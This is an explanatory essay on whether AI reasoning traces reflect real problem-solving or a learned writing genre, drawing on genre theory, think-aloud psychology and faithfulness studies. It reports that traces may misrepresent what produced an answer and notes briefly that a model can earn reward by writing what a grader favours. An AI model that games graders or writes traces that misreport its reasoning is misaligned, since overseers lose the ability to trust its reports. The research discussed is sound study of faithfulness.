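# Does the shared structure of AI reasoning traces reflect common problem-solving or a learned genre?

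## What is a reasoning trace, and what are the rival explanations of its shape?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a problem and giving its final answer. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have trained many language models to write long traces, and these reasoning models are much better than earlier ones at mathematics and programming. Models from competing companies write similar traces, in which they restate the problem, make a plan, calculate, express doubt, check and conclude, in roughly that order.

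Researchers disagree about why traces share these steps. The steps may be necessary for any solver of hard problems, or the models may have learned a genre, meaning a recognised kind of text with conventional parts, such as a sermon or a lab report. The answer matters to anyone who reads a trace to find out how a model reached its conclusion, because a model can write the conventional steps without doing the work they describe.

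Here is an invented trace for a simple problem. A cinema has 14 rows of 12 seats, and 9 seats are broken. How many seats can people use?

| Sentence in the invented trace | Its job |
|---|---|
| The question asks how many seats still work in 14 rows of 12 if 9 are broken. | Restates the problem |
| I'll find the total first and then subtract the broken ones. | Plans |
| 14 times 12 is 158. | Calculates, wrongly |
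| Wait, that looks too small. | Expresses doubt |
| 14 times 10 is 140 and 14 times 2 is 28, so the total is 168. | Recalculates and corrects |
| 168 minus 9 is 159. | Calculates |
| Adding the 9 back gives 168, so that works. | Checks |
| The answer is 159 seats. | Concludes |

The right-hand column would fit a trace about chemistry just as well. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, built a labelling scheme on this separation of job from topic, with eight labels for steps and fourteen for the links between them. In it, the opening sentence is a "restatement", the doubt is a "reflection", and an "attack" link connects the corrected total to the wrong one. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, took most of their eight labels from research on people solving mathematics problems aloud. When pairs of annotators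 independently labelled 31 traces with the ReasoningFlow scheme, they agreed closely, scoring 0.89 for the steps on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. So readers can reliably recognise the jobs in the text, but their agreement doesn't show whether the model had detected an error when it wrote "Wait" or merely wrote a word that is common at such points.

### How a model writes a trace, and why writing helps

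A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means joining the new token to the end. Nothing else passes from one cycle to the next. In practice the software stores some earlier calculations to save time, but the store holds only what the model could work out again from the tokens.

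Levy and colleagues compare this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add only one word to the board between resets. They would write down intermediate results because they would otherwise forget them. In the cinema trace, "168" is one such result, and later steps can use it without repeating the multiplication. The comparison has some experimental support. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that tokens in a trace store intermediate values much as variables do in a program, although the experiments covered only two artificial tasks and one small model.

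Writing also gives a model more computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, and each new token gets one pass through those layers. A calculation with more dependent steps than one pass can hold has to continue through the written tokens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much computation can happen between one readable token and the next by counting the longest chain of simple operations in which each depends on the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they put the upper bound at 4,490 operations for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. These bounds don't measure how much reasoning takes place, but they also don't imply that a model has to write anything down for a sum as small as the cinema one.

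Theorists have studied how much the extra passes add to what a transformer can compute. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth, given *T* written steps, can solve any problem that a logic circuit with *T* gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that if the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, a certain type of transformer can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Both results concern what a transformer could do with the right internal settings, and neither requires the steps to be sentences or to mean what a reader would take them to mean.

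*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that, on certain problems whose parts can be worked on in parallel, transformers with suitable training did better when they wrote a row of dots before answering. The dots carry no results, so the gain came only from the additional passes through the model. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each number from the ones before it, but adds 10 to every number it writes down and subtracts 10 whenever it uses one. The program would still compute the sequence correctly, but its notes would mislead anyone who read them. A trace can therefore be indispensable to the answer and still be a poor account of how the model reached it. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how far a trace reports what actually determined the answer.

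### How developers keep the trace apart from the answer

A model generates its trace and its answer in the same loop. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two downloadable models that use special tokens to assign each stretch of text to a channel, "analysis" for the trace or "final" for the answer. Software then sends the channels to different places. The programmer Ronacher points out in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that the text between these markers is ordinary text, and that the model separates its working from its answer because it was trained to. Training shapes the answer to suit a reader, but in models rewarded only for correct answers, the trace may take any form that leads to one.

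Users of commercial models rarely see raw reasoning traces. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes a process in which the model Claude "restates what is being asked", tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. But the company returns at most a summary, which a different model writes. In the page's example, the summary for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 names a method, gives three lines of calculation and states the result, without restating the question or expressing doubt. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the original trace was that plain. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also withhold raw traces from their commercial models, so research on the shape of traces relies heavily on models with public weights.

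### Three ways to train a reasoning model

All three methods below start from a base model, which has learned only to continue text from sources such as web pages and books. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it to imitate chosen examples by raising the probability of each token in them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first widely used reasoning model, shows how directly this can shape a trace. For an early stage of training, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples, preferring first-person traces that begin by understanding the problem and then reason with reflection and verification. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, and another model then rewrote more of them in the same style. DeepSeek cautions that the resulting vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

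Reinforcement learning needs no examples to imitate. The model tries problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. With an outcome reward, only the final answer counts towards success. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, in this way, adding only a reward for placing the reasoning between the required tags. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt's score $r_i$ became an advantage relative to its group:

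$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the tags are in place in all of them, each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. That number applies to the whole attempt, so a decisive calculation gets the same credit as a "wait" that adds nothing. Over many problems, useful sentences become more likely because they appear more often in right attempts. There is no such pressure for or against a harmless habit. The method also penalises drift from a recent version of the model, which slows any change in how it writes. R1-Zero's score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer.

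Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. A small "student" model can gain much of a larger "teacher" model's skill this way, and it also picks up the teacher's style. DeepSeek released several small models distilled from R1. A model can also be trained on another model's outputs by accident. DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

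### Three explanations of the likeness

One explanation is that the problems demand the same operations. Anyone solving a multi-step problem with little memory has to keep track of the goal, divide up the work, store partial results and catch mistakes. The person at the whiteboard would do all of this, and so would any two models with no training text in common. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes a similar view in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, where he says of a recent mathematical proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

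A second possibility is that the models learned the same kind of writing. Base models train on textbooks, worked solutions and forum answers, and developers then add examples with a preferred layout. A model trained on these texts will write a checking step where one usually appears, whatever computation is happening inside it. Genres structure human writing in the same way, whatever the subject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a related reason to expect traces to be in readable language, which is that imitation of human text has so far shaped them more than reasoning training has.

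The remaining explanation is that the trace is a functional convention, a learned form of writing that also helps the writer solve the problem. For example, schools in different countries teach different layouts for long division. Arithmetic alone does not require any particular layout, but pupils who abandon the one they learned make more mistakes. On this view, a model learns the habit of restating and checking from other texts, and reinforcement learning preserves the habit because it raises the rate of correct answers.

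Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who calls traces "mumblings" in the Quanta article, denies that the words narrate a reasoning process. He thinks they make the model more likely to retrieve a good continuation, much as muttering can jog a person's memory. His position is hard to classify because it treats the words as useful but their meaning as largely incidental. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that traces improve answers, that they do not necessarily reflect what goes on inside the model, and that much of the text can be removed without harm. A writing convention that helps the model answer could have all three properties.

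### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations come apart on five tests.

| Test | The problems demand it | The models learned a genre | It is a functional convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the shape vary with the task? | Closely: each task gets the operations it needs | Little: the same parts appear whatever the task | The parts persist, and their proportions follow the task |
| Does it vary with the model's ancestry? | No: unrelated models converge | Yes: models with shared training text are most alike | In wording and layout, but less in the steps that affect success |
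| Do answers survive when the content is corrupted? | No | Yes, as long as the form is intact | On familiar problems, but less so on harder ones |
| Does the text agree with the model's internal states? | Yes: written doubt goes with real uncertainty | Only by accident | Where the model needs the writing, and less elsewhere |
| Do the parts appear on problems that need no reasoning? | No | Yes, in full | Often, as a leftover habit |

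No single row is enough to decide between the explanations. Lee and colleagues found that the structure of traces varies with the task, which counts against a rigid template, but human genres also vary with their subject. Comparing models with and without shared ancestry looks like a cleaner test. Li and colleagues found that a student model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) used 11.4% of its tokens for verification, close to the 10.2% used by its far larger teacher, DeepSeek-R1. A learned genre would produce this similarity, but so would the student learning a good method from its teacher. The test also needs models with no common ancestry, which are hard to find when one company's outputs turn up in web pages that another company trains on.

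Corrupting the content of traces separates form from substance more directly. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on school-style arithmetic problems, each paired with a trace from a different problem. One such model still correctly answered 82% of problems like those it had trained on. But models trained on correct traces did far better on problems that needed longer reasoning. This is roughly what we would expect from the table's last column, at least for models trained specially for the experiment.

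To compare a trace with internal states, researchers have to look inside the network or stop the trace early and ask for the answer, but a mismatch is sometimes visible in the text alone. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested models on counting tasks of growing length, up to and past the point where each began to fail. Several models used the same template before and after that point. Of 80 correct answers beyond it, 30 came with traces that contained no actual count, so those answers must have come from something other than the written steps.

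Easy problems provide some of the most intuitive support for the learned-genre explanation. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Models*, report that reasoning models often write excessively long traces even for simple questions. *CODA* (2026) examines simple word problems, including one about a boy who finds 65 wrappers and 5 bottle caps, which requires only subtracting 5 from 65. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning often restated such problems and elaborated on irrelevant details, while a version trained to match its effort to the difficulty went straight to the calculation. Developers can therefore remove the extra text, and Anthropic's models may skip the trace altogether on a simple request, so a short trace on an easy problem is weak evidence that the problem alone determines the trace's shape. DeepSeek even supplied example traces for trivial sums. Its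 example for 5 + 4 states the task, adds the numbers and draws a conclusion with "therefore".

### Why likeness alone cannot decide

The demands of the problem and a learned genre can explain different parts of the same trace. In the cinema trace, the solver must represent the total, 168, in some form before subtracting 9 from it, but the arithmetic doesn't require the word "Wait" or a first-person plan. The causes can also act in sequence. People wrote down their solutions in forms that suited the limits of human memory, base models learned those forms from the texts, and reinforcement learning then favoured whichever forms led to correct answers. A check produced by such a history may be both a convention and a real safeguard, and the balance between the two may differ from one problem to the next.

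The traces of different models would look alike if the models faced common demands, if they were trained on common text, or if a useful habit passed from model to model. An observation favors one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation, and the likeness between models is about equally probable under all three. Finding the same restating, doubting and checking in another company's new model would hardly change the odds, since models that learned from each other's outputs are not independent evidence.

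## How does a genre give texts the same structure whatever they are about?

Texts on unrelated subjects can share a structure because their writers face the same kind of situation and have the same purpose. Someone giving a eulogy for a baker has different facts to report from someone giving one for a judge, but both will probably explain how they knew the dead person, tell a story or two and end with a farewell, because they are speaking to mourners and have heard eulogies before.

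The rhetoric scholar Miller, in *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)*, summarises the best-known theory of this kind, which she first published in 1984. She defines a genre as a typified response to a recurring situation, meaning that people have come to treat many separate occasions as the same kind and have a customary way of responding to them. Earlier theorists had defined genres by their content or structure. Miller explains in a university profile, NC State's *Prof's Pioneering Work Hailed*, that she wanted a definition based on action instead, meaning what the writer does to an audience by writing. Applied linguists took up the idea for teaching because their students found it easier to write a scientific report once they could recognise the features such reports share. The article is now so central that Auken (2020), in *On Genre as Social Action, Uptake,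 and Modest Grand Theory*, describes looking for it first in the bibliography of any unfamiliar work on genre.

Miller's definition of a genre requires more than a shared layout. She considered the environmental impact statement, which a 1969 US law required for every major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. By 1975 agencies had produced about 10,000 of these documents, all with the same label, the same legal function and obviously similar forms. Miller concluded that they were not a genre, because their form, content and purpose did not combine into an action that readers could make sense of. For example, environmental scientists deal in probabilities, but the rules for the documents required objectivity and exact quantities. Different groups of readers also wanted different things from them. Whether reasoning traces are a genre in Miller's sense therefore depends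 on what they do and for whom, as well as on their regular parts.

### Three moves in a research introduction

The linguist John Swales divided one genre, the introduction to a research article, into three moves, each a stretch of text that does one job. UMass' *Typical Research Genre Structure* lists the smaller steps that make up each move. Writers first establish a territory by claiming that a topic is important, making general statements about it or reviewing earlier research. They then establish a niche, usually by pointing out a gap, though they may also dispute an earlier claim, raise a question or continue a line of work. Finally, they occupy the niche by announcing the new study or stating its purpose, sometimes adding the main findings and an outline of the article.

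Here are two invented openings that make all three moves.

| Move | Opening on hedgehogs | Opening on street music |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a territory | Hedgehog numbers have fallen on farmland, and many recent studies have examined the causes. | Street musicians played a central part in spreading popular songs in nineteenth-century cities. |
| Establish a niche | However, few researchers have counted hedgehogs in cemeteries. | Historians have relied on police records, though, which rarely name the songs. |
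| Occupy the niche | This article reports a two-year count in twelve city cemeteries. | We use the diaries of four barrel-organ players to reconstruct what they performed. |

The two writers work in very different fields, ecology and music history, but both have to persuade editors and readers, who have more articles than time, that the subject is worth reading about and that the article adds something new. The moves are a customary way to do that. They don't have to match how the research came about. The hedgehog researcher may have chosen the topic because they lived next to a cemetery, and the biologist Peter Medawar complained that scientific papers in general misrepresent the thinking behind them.

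### How closely real introductions follow the model

*A Genre Analysis of English and Turkish Research Article Introductions* (Kafes, 2018) compared 25 introductions that American authors wrote in English with 50 by Turkish authors, half in English and half in Turkish. All 75 established a territory and presented the new study. All 25 American introductions also established a niche, but only 19 of the Turkish authors' 25 English introductions and 18 of their 25 Turkish ones did. Other researchers have found the niche less often in Chinese, Swedish, Thai, Korean and several other bodies of writing.

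Kafes suspects a cultural cause: pointing out a gap can mean criticising colleagues, and Turkish authors may carry a habit of avoiding this into their English. But the American articles came from international journals and the Turkish authors' articles from journals based in Turkey, so the difference could also be due to audience. Some researchers Kafes cites explain the Swedish case this way, arguing that scholars in a small community have little need to compete for research space. If they are right, writers establish a niche when their situation calls for it, as Miller's theory would lead us to expect.

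Introductions also vary a lot within one language and discipline. Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026), in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, cite a 2007 finding that two branches of applied linguistics use "different and almost unrelated" move structures. In the 76 applied-linguistics articles they analysed, 28% of the introductions left out a whole move, and two thirds returned to an earlier one. Four of the articles were by authors who discuss Swales's model or similar analysis in their work, and none of their introductions kept to the standard order. Swales's model is best read as a description of what authors tend to do, and they select from it.

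### What models do with the same genre

Sadallah and colleagues took these articles from a collection that other researchers had assembled and annotated, and used them to compare human authors with language models. They gave four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B) the body of each article without its introduction, details of the works cited in the original introduction, and a target length. For each article, each model wrote one introduction from a plain instruction and another after reading Swales's definitions, for a total of 608 introductions.

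GPT-5.5 then labelled every introduction, human and generated. The researchers checked its labelling on 32 human introductions that experts had already annotated. GPT-5.5 chose the same move as the experts for 90% of sentences, and two graduate students, who each labelled half of the introductions, did so for 91%. On the finer steps, GPT-5.5 matched the experts for 69% of sentences, and the students matched them for 75%. GPT-5.5 was much worse than the students at spotting claims that a topic is important, so results about that step are less reliable than results about whole moves.

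| Measure | Human authors | Models, plain instruction | Models, with Swales's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of the 3 moves used | 2.67 | 2.93 to 2.97 | 2.99 to 3.00 |
| Average number of the 10 steps used | 5.3 | 6.1 to 6.8 | 6.6 to 7.4 |
| Different move sequences in 76 introductions | 36 | 14 to 35 | 8 to 25 |
| Introductions that return to an earlier move | 66% | 67% to 95% | 50% to 87% |

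The models tended to include every part of the structure. When a human author had left out the niche, the gap or the claim of importance, between 86% and 96% of the generated versions included it. The models became more uniform when they were given the definitions, although the instructions said that the moves could come in any order. Some models were less rigid than others. With the plain instruction, Qwen produced 35 different sequences, almost as many as the human authors, and three of the four models returned to earlier moves about as often as people did.

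A student from outside the project then judged 120 introductions, half written by humans and half by Claude, and correctly identified the source of 90%. The student recognised all 30 that Claude had written with Swales's definitions and 24 of the 30 it had written without them. The student nearly always cited structure as a reason and seldom cited writing style. However, the student had read a summary of the structural differences beforehand and so knew to look for them.

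These results show that a model can learn the parts of a genre and supply them where a human writer saw no need. The learned-genre explanation predicts the same of reasoning traces, for instance when a model restates and checks a trivial sum. The evidence is indirect, though. Sadallah and colleagues asked for an introduction without telling the models which journal it was for, so the models had less reason than the human authors to leave anything out. The models also faced no penalty for an unnecessary gap statement, whereas a bad step in a trace can lead to a wrong answer, which training on outcomes discourages.

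### Register, genre and style in a trace

Traces have distinctive wording as well as distinctive parts. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad sort such features of texts by what explains them.

Register features are common throughout a kind of text because they suit its situation and purpose. An analyst finds them by describing the situation, looking for unusually frequent features, and working out how the two are related. Friends in conversation often say "I" and "you" and ask questions because they are talking directly to each other. News reporters do this less because they have no particular person to address. Genre features belong to the complete text and may occur only once, often at the beginning or end. They are often conventional, like the greeting in a letter. Style features also recur throughout a text, but they reflect the taste of an author or a period.

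Intermediate results in a trace are a clear case of register, because the situation requires them. A model solving a problem can carry results forward only by writing them down. In the cinema trace, later steps depend on "140", "28" and "168". The restatement at the start and "The answer is 159 seats" at the end look like genre features, because each occurs once and marks a boundary of the text. The choice of "Wait" over "Hmm" or "Hold on" looks like style, since any of them could introduce the correction.

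A feature that looks conventional may still help the model solve the problem. Restating the problem may help by putting the goal into simpler words just before the model plans. "Wait" may make a recalculation more likely than "Hmm" does, if different things followed the two words in the training text. Researchers can test whether a feature serves the task by changing it and checking whether the answers get worse.

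Biber and Conrad's idea of register also shows that a feature can be both learned and useful. People learn the language of conversation from other speakers, and it still suits conversation. A useful convention in a reasoning trace would be similar, except that Biber and Conrad write about communication between people, whereas a model also uses the results it writes in a trace to calculate.

A large comparison suggests that models share common moves in their traces but that each has its own manner. In *ReasonOps*, Lee (2026) grouped the three-token phrases that open sentences in 44,662 traces from 12 models and found seven recurring moves, including backtracking, inferring and hypothesising. But a classifier could tell which model had written a trace, scoring 0.987 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human authors who write in the same genre can be just as recognisable. However,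 the classifier used the arrangement of the moves as well as the wording, so not everything that identifies a model is style in Biber and Conrad's sense.

### Does a trace have an audience?

Miller holds that rhetoric is essentially an attempt to influence someone else, which makes it harder to compare reasoning traces to genres. An outcome reward depends only on the answer, so a clear trace and a garbled one get the same reward if they lead to the same answer. Because the trace doesn't have to persuade anyone, this reward provides no incentive for the kind of moves that Swales described, and the regular shape of traces would need another explanation, such as the demands of the problems.

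Traces differ from texts that people write to persuade. Lee and colleagues designed the ReasoningFlow labelling scheme after judging that neither of two established ways of analysing long texts fully suits reasoning traces. One, Rhetorical Structure Theory, labels the relations between clauses, such as cause or elaboration, with more than 20 categories that cover the author's rhetorical intentions. The other maps an argument, typically as a tree in which premises support a main claim. Such a tree would be awkward for a trace in which the model tries a method, abandons it and begins again.

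One answer to the objection is that people often write for themselves. Miller discusses a telephone survey of 233 bloggers in which 52% said they wrote for themselves and 33% for an audience. She still treats the personal blog as a genre, and counts clarifying one's own thoughts among its functions. A model is likewise the first reader of its own trace. It needs results it can use, but unlike a journal editor, it has no use for an argument that the problem is important. The comparison is imperfect because the bloggers published their work where others could find it.

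Traces have other readers at other stages of a model's development. DeepSeek's annotators read and rewrote traces for its model to imitate. Developers who select good traces for training have to read them or have a program do so. Where a grader scores the reasoning as well as the answer, a model can earn reward by writing what the grader scores highly. Student models trained on a teacher's traces also learn the conventions in them. Any of these readers can shape a trace even if the last stage of training rewards only answers.

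A writing habit can also persist when there is no longer a reader. People who write many business emails sometimes sign text messages to their families with their full names. Similarly, a model that learned to explain its working from textbooks and forum answers, which were written for readers, could go on explaining when no one is reading. An outcome reward does not discourage a harmless habit unless it is combined with some other pressure, such as a penalty on length. The objection is therefore stronger against the idea that models write conventional traces to persuade someone than against the idea that they learned the form from people who did.

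When developers want a trace both to help the model and to look sensible to people, it resembles Miller's impact statements, whose readers wanted different things from the same document. A human curator may be reassured by a check that doesn't help the model, and may be unable to read a terse note that does.

### Can learning a genre train thought?

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that children first learn language to communicate with other people, then begin to talk to themselves, and that this private speech comes to direct their attention and actions. In *Genre and Cognitive Development*, Bazerman, who studies writing, draws on Vygotsky to propose that genres can work in a similar way throughout life, starting as ways to communicate and becoming tools for thinking. A genre gives the writer a certain kind of problem, a form for the solution and tools for reaching it. Someone who has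 to write a comparison must look for similarities and differences, and with enough practice may begin to notice them without being asked.

If this is right, the contrast between a learned genre and real problem-solving is too sharp. A student who learns the convention of ending a proof with a check may become better at finding mistakes. A model could benefit similarly from learned conventions, although Bazerman's theory is about people, and a language model's training is very different from a child's social life.

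The evidence that a genre changes how people think is modest. Bazerman reports that a 1993 review of studies on writing as a way to learn found their results inconclusive. A 2004 analysis of 48 studies found small positive effects across most levels of education, but a negative effect for American pupils in grades 6 to 8, who are roughly 11 to 14 years old. The paper speculates that pupils at that stage were struggling with new forms of writing, which got in the way of the subject matter. Writing tasks that asked students to reflect, for instance on what confused them, were associated with larger gains. This fits the idea that writing down one's doubts can be useful, but most of the studies measured conventional school achievement, so they don't show that a genre changes how someone thinks.

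In *Domain-specific cognitive development through written genres in a teacher education program*, Bazerman, Simon and colleagues (2013) tried to examine more directly the link between written genres and cognitive development, which they noted earlier research had not demonstrated. They followed six trainee teachers in California for a year and sorted the sentences in the trainees' written work by how they explained classroom events. The scale ran from blaming a fixed trait, such as a pupil's insecurity, at the low end to treating the class as a changing system and considering how a teacher might act on it at the top.

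The assignment made a large difference. Sentences at the top level made up 28% of the trainees' final theses but only 3% of their teaching portfolios. Within the portfolios, they made up 23% of the section for overall reflection and 1% of the section on instruction. The same six people wrote both sections, so the difference can't come from who was writing. Writers tend to produce reflective sentences in the parts of a document that call for reflection.

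Bazerman and colleagues recognised that this alone would not show a change in thinking, because sentences in an assigned genre show only that the writer can produce what the assignment requires. They looked for the same kinds of thought in discussions and online comments from another class, where the trainees could say whatever occurred to them. They found no statistically significant transfer, although some individual examples suggested it. In the theses, higher-level sentences were more common in the last set of classroom evidence than in the first, which the trainees had drafted about four months earlier. But the trainees were also gaining teaching experience during those months, and the study had no comparison group. The statistical tests also treated the sentences as independent, although only six people wrote them all.

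One trainee, who felt overwhelmed in the classroom, found it hard to write the thesis at all. She knew what the genre required, but needed three rounds of revision and her reviewers' comments to produce the analysis that the programme expected.

Similarly, a sentence that expresses doubt in a reasoning trace is good evidence that the model has learned where such sentences go. To tell whether the model has also become better at detecting errors, researchers need evidence beyond the wording, such as whether it catches a mistake planted in its reasoning.

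## Do human records of thinking show how people think?

People also leave records of their thinking, and scientists have long disagreed about how far to trust them. People write some of these records, such as scientific papers, after finishing the work. Others are recordings of people talking while they solve a problem, which psychologists call think-aloud protocols. A reasoning trace resembles both in some ways, so it may share their known weaknesses.

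### Polished reports

In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (Medawar, 1964), Peter Medawar argued that the scientific paper is a fraud because its traditional form gives readers a false idea of the thinking that led to the results. He didn't mean that scientists invent or misinterpret their facts. In the traditional form, the author describes the field, earlier work and the methods, then lists the results without comment, and asks what they might mean only in the discussion. The author has to pretend that their mind was "an empty vessel" into which the facts flowed.

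Medawar blamed this form on a belief in induction, the idea that scientists begin with unprejudiced observations and build general theories from them. He gave three reasons for rejecting it. Nobody observes without prejudice, because what people notice depends on what they have seen before. Discovering a theory and testing it are separate acts, but John Stuart Mill, the main source of the idea, expected induction to do both. Nobody can be certain of a generalisation that contains more information than the observations behind it. Medawar preferred a view he took from the philosophers Karl Popper and William Whewell, in which scientists start with a guess and then test it with experiments. The guess determines which experiments they do and which observations they treat as relevant.

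Suppose the hedgehog researcher from the invented introduction guessed that cemeteries are safe for hedgehogs because few dogs go there, and did the count because of that guess. In a conventional paper, the researcher would present the counts first and mention dogs only in the discussion, as if the idea had come from the counts. Every sentence could be true, but the order would mislead readers about how the researcher thought.

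Medawar offered an argument but no measurements. He called his own account of discovery a hypothesis and left the evidence to later speakers. The traditional form of the scientific paper can also be defended, because someone who wants to know whether hedgehogs live in cemeteries needs the method and the counts but not the history of the idea. The form becomes a problem when people use papers to learn how researchers think. Susan Howitt and Anna Wilson, who returned to Medawar's question in 2014, worried that textbooks and research articles give undergraduates a misleading picture of research. Language models learn from many of the same textbooks and articles.

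### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can reliably report what they are attending to, because they hold it in short-term memory, a small store of information in current use. If a thought is already in words, saying it aloud adds very little work. Someone who is thinking in pictures has to put them into words, but doesn't need any new thoughts to do so. Explaining one's reasons, however, often changes what one thinks about, because it requires looking for information that the task didn't need.

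Psychologists who use the method therefore ask people to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind, without explaining it to anyone. Many people, especially students, find this hard because they expect to have to explain themselves. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend practising on simple tasks first, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Someone might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". A listener has to work out that 144 and 720 are 6 times 24 and 30 times 24, which add up to the answer. People thinking aloud seldom finish their sentences or correct their slips. To interpret the fragments, researchers first work out the different ways to solve the task, then see which one the fragments fit.

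People who explain their thinking to a listener produce a much more readable record. They use connected sentences and correct what is unclear. But they also tend to choose more orderly methods, which are easier to explain, and they often perform better as a result. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which students who explained study material to themselves understood and remembered more of it than a comparison group. The more readable record is therefore a worse guide to how the person would have thought in silence.

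Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this theory in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The studies compared people who spoke while working with people who worked silently. On average, thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy, while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. However, Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns.

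Ericsson and Simon also report that people of similar skill have similar thoughts when they work on the same task, and that these thoughts fit what the task requires. If the task can explain similarities between people, it might also explain similarities between models. However, Ericsson and Simon add that people get their knowledge and problem-solving techniques from other people and from books, and that nobody is likely to use calculus unless their culture knows about it. So even people can solve problems in similar ways partly because they learned the same methods.

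### Why people misreport causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often don't know what caused their own behaviour. In one experiment, volunteers took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some first took an inert pill after hearing that it would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which shocks also tend to cause. These volunteers tolerated four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. But when the experimenters asked why they had taken so much, they typically didn't know, or suggested reasons such as having got used to shocks by building radios as a teenager. Only 3 of the 12 volunteers who answered these questions said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill.

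Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When Maier asked how they had got the idea, fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Maier had also shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. All of those who saw it before the real hint said that it had helped them and that the real hint had not.

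Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it. These explanations will be right when the real cause is obvious, but an observer could have made the same guess.

People can report the contents of their thoughts fairly well even when they are wrong about the causes. This makes the two pairs of authors' evidence easier to reconcile than Hurlburt (1990) suggests in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, which treats them as representatives of the polarised debate about introspection. Ericsson and Simon argue that people report inaccurately when researchers ask for information they never attended to, because they have to infer an answer. The volunteers in the shock experiment said they had been too worried about the shocks to think about the pill, so they had no such thought to remember. If Maier's participants had been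 thinking aloud, a recording would probably have captured the idea of a pendulum when it occurred to them, but not where it came from.

Ericsson and Simon also explain how to tell a good report from a weak one. If someone says they solved a puzzle by using subgoals, this is poor evidence, because they could easily say so without remembering anything. But if they immediately name particular subgoals that fit the puzzle and the rest of the evidence, their answer is much harder to explain unless they remember the steps.

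### Schoenfeld's episodes

In the 1980s the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld used recordings of this kind to study how students and professional mathematicians solve unfamiliar mathematics problems. He often put students in pairs so that they would talk naturally. He then divided the transcripts into episodes, each a stretch in which the solver was doing one kind of activity.

| Episode | What the solver does |
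|---|---|
| Reading | Reads the problem and takes in its conditions |
| Analysis | Tries to understand the problem, for instance by simplifying or rephrasing it |
| Exploration | Searches more loosely for something that might help |
| Planning | Chooses a series of steps |
| Implementation | Carries out the steps |
| Verification | Checks the result |

Li and colleagues later adapted Schoenfeld's episodes to label models' reasoning traces. Many of Schoenfeld's students did not follow the sequence of episodes, although it looks natural. They read the problem, quickly chose an approach and kept at it until they ran out of time. A mathematician working on an equally unfamiliar problem spent much longer on analysis and kept asking whether the current approach was worth continuing. Schoenfeld taught students to ask themselves such questions because they seldom did so unprompted.

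This casts some doubt on the idea that the problems themselves give traces their familiar shape. If every solver had to analyse, plan and check, the students would have done so too. The students may have failed because they skipped these steps, which would mean that only solvers who succeed at hard problems have to take them. But textbooks and teachers also recommend the steps, so a model could have learned them as advice about how a good solution should look.

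### People and models on the same problems

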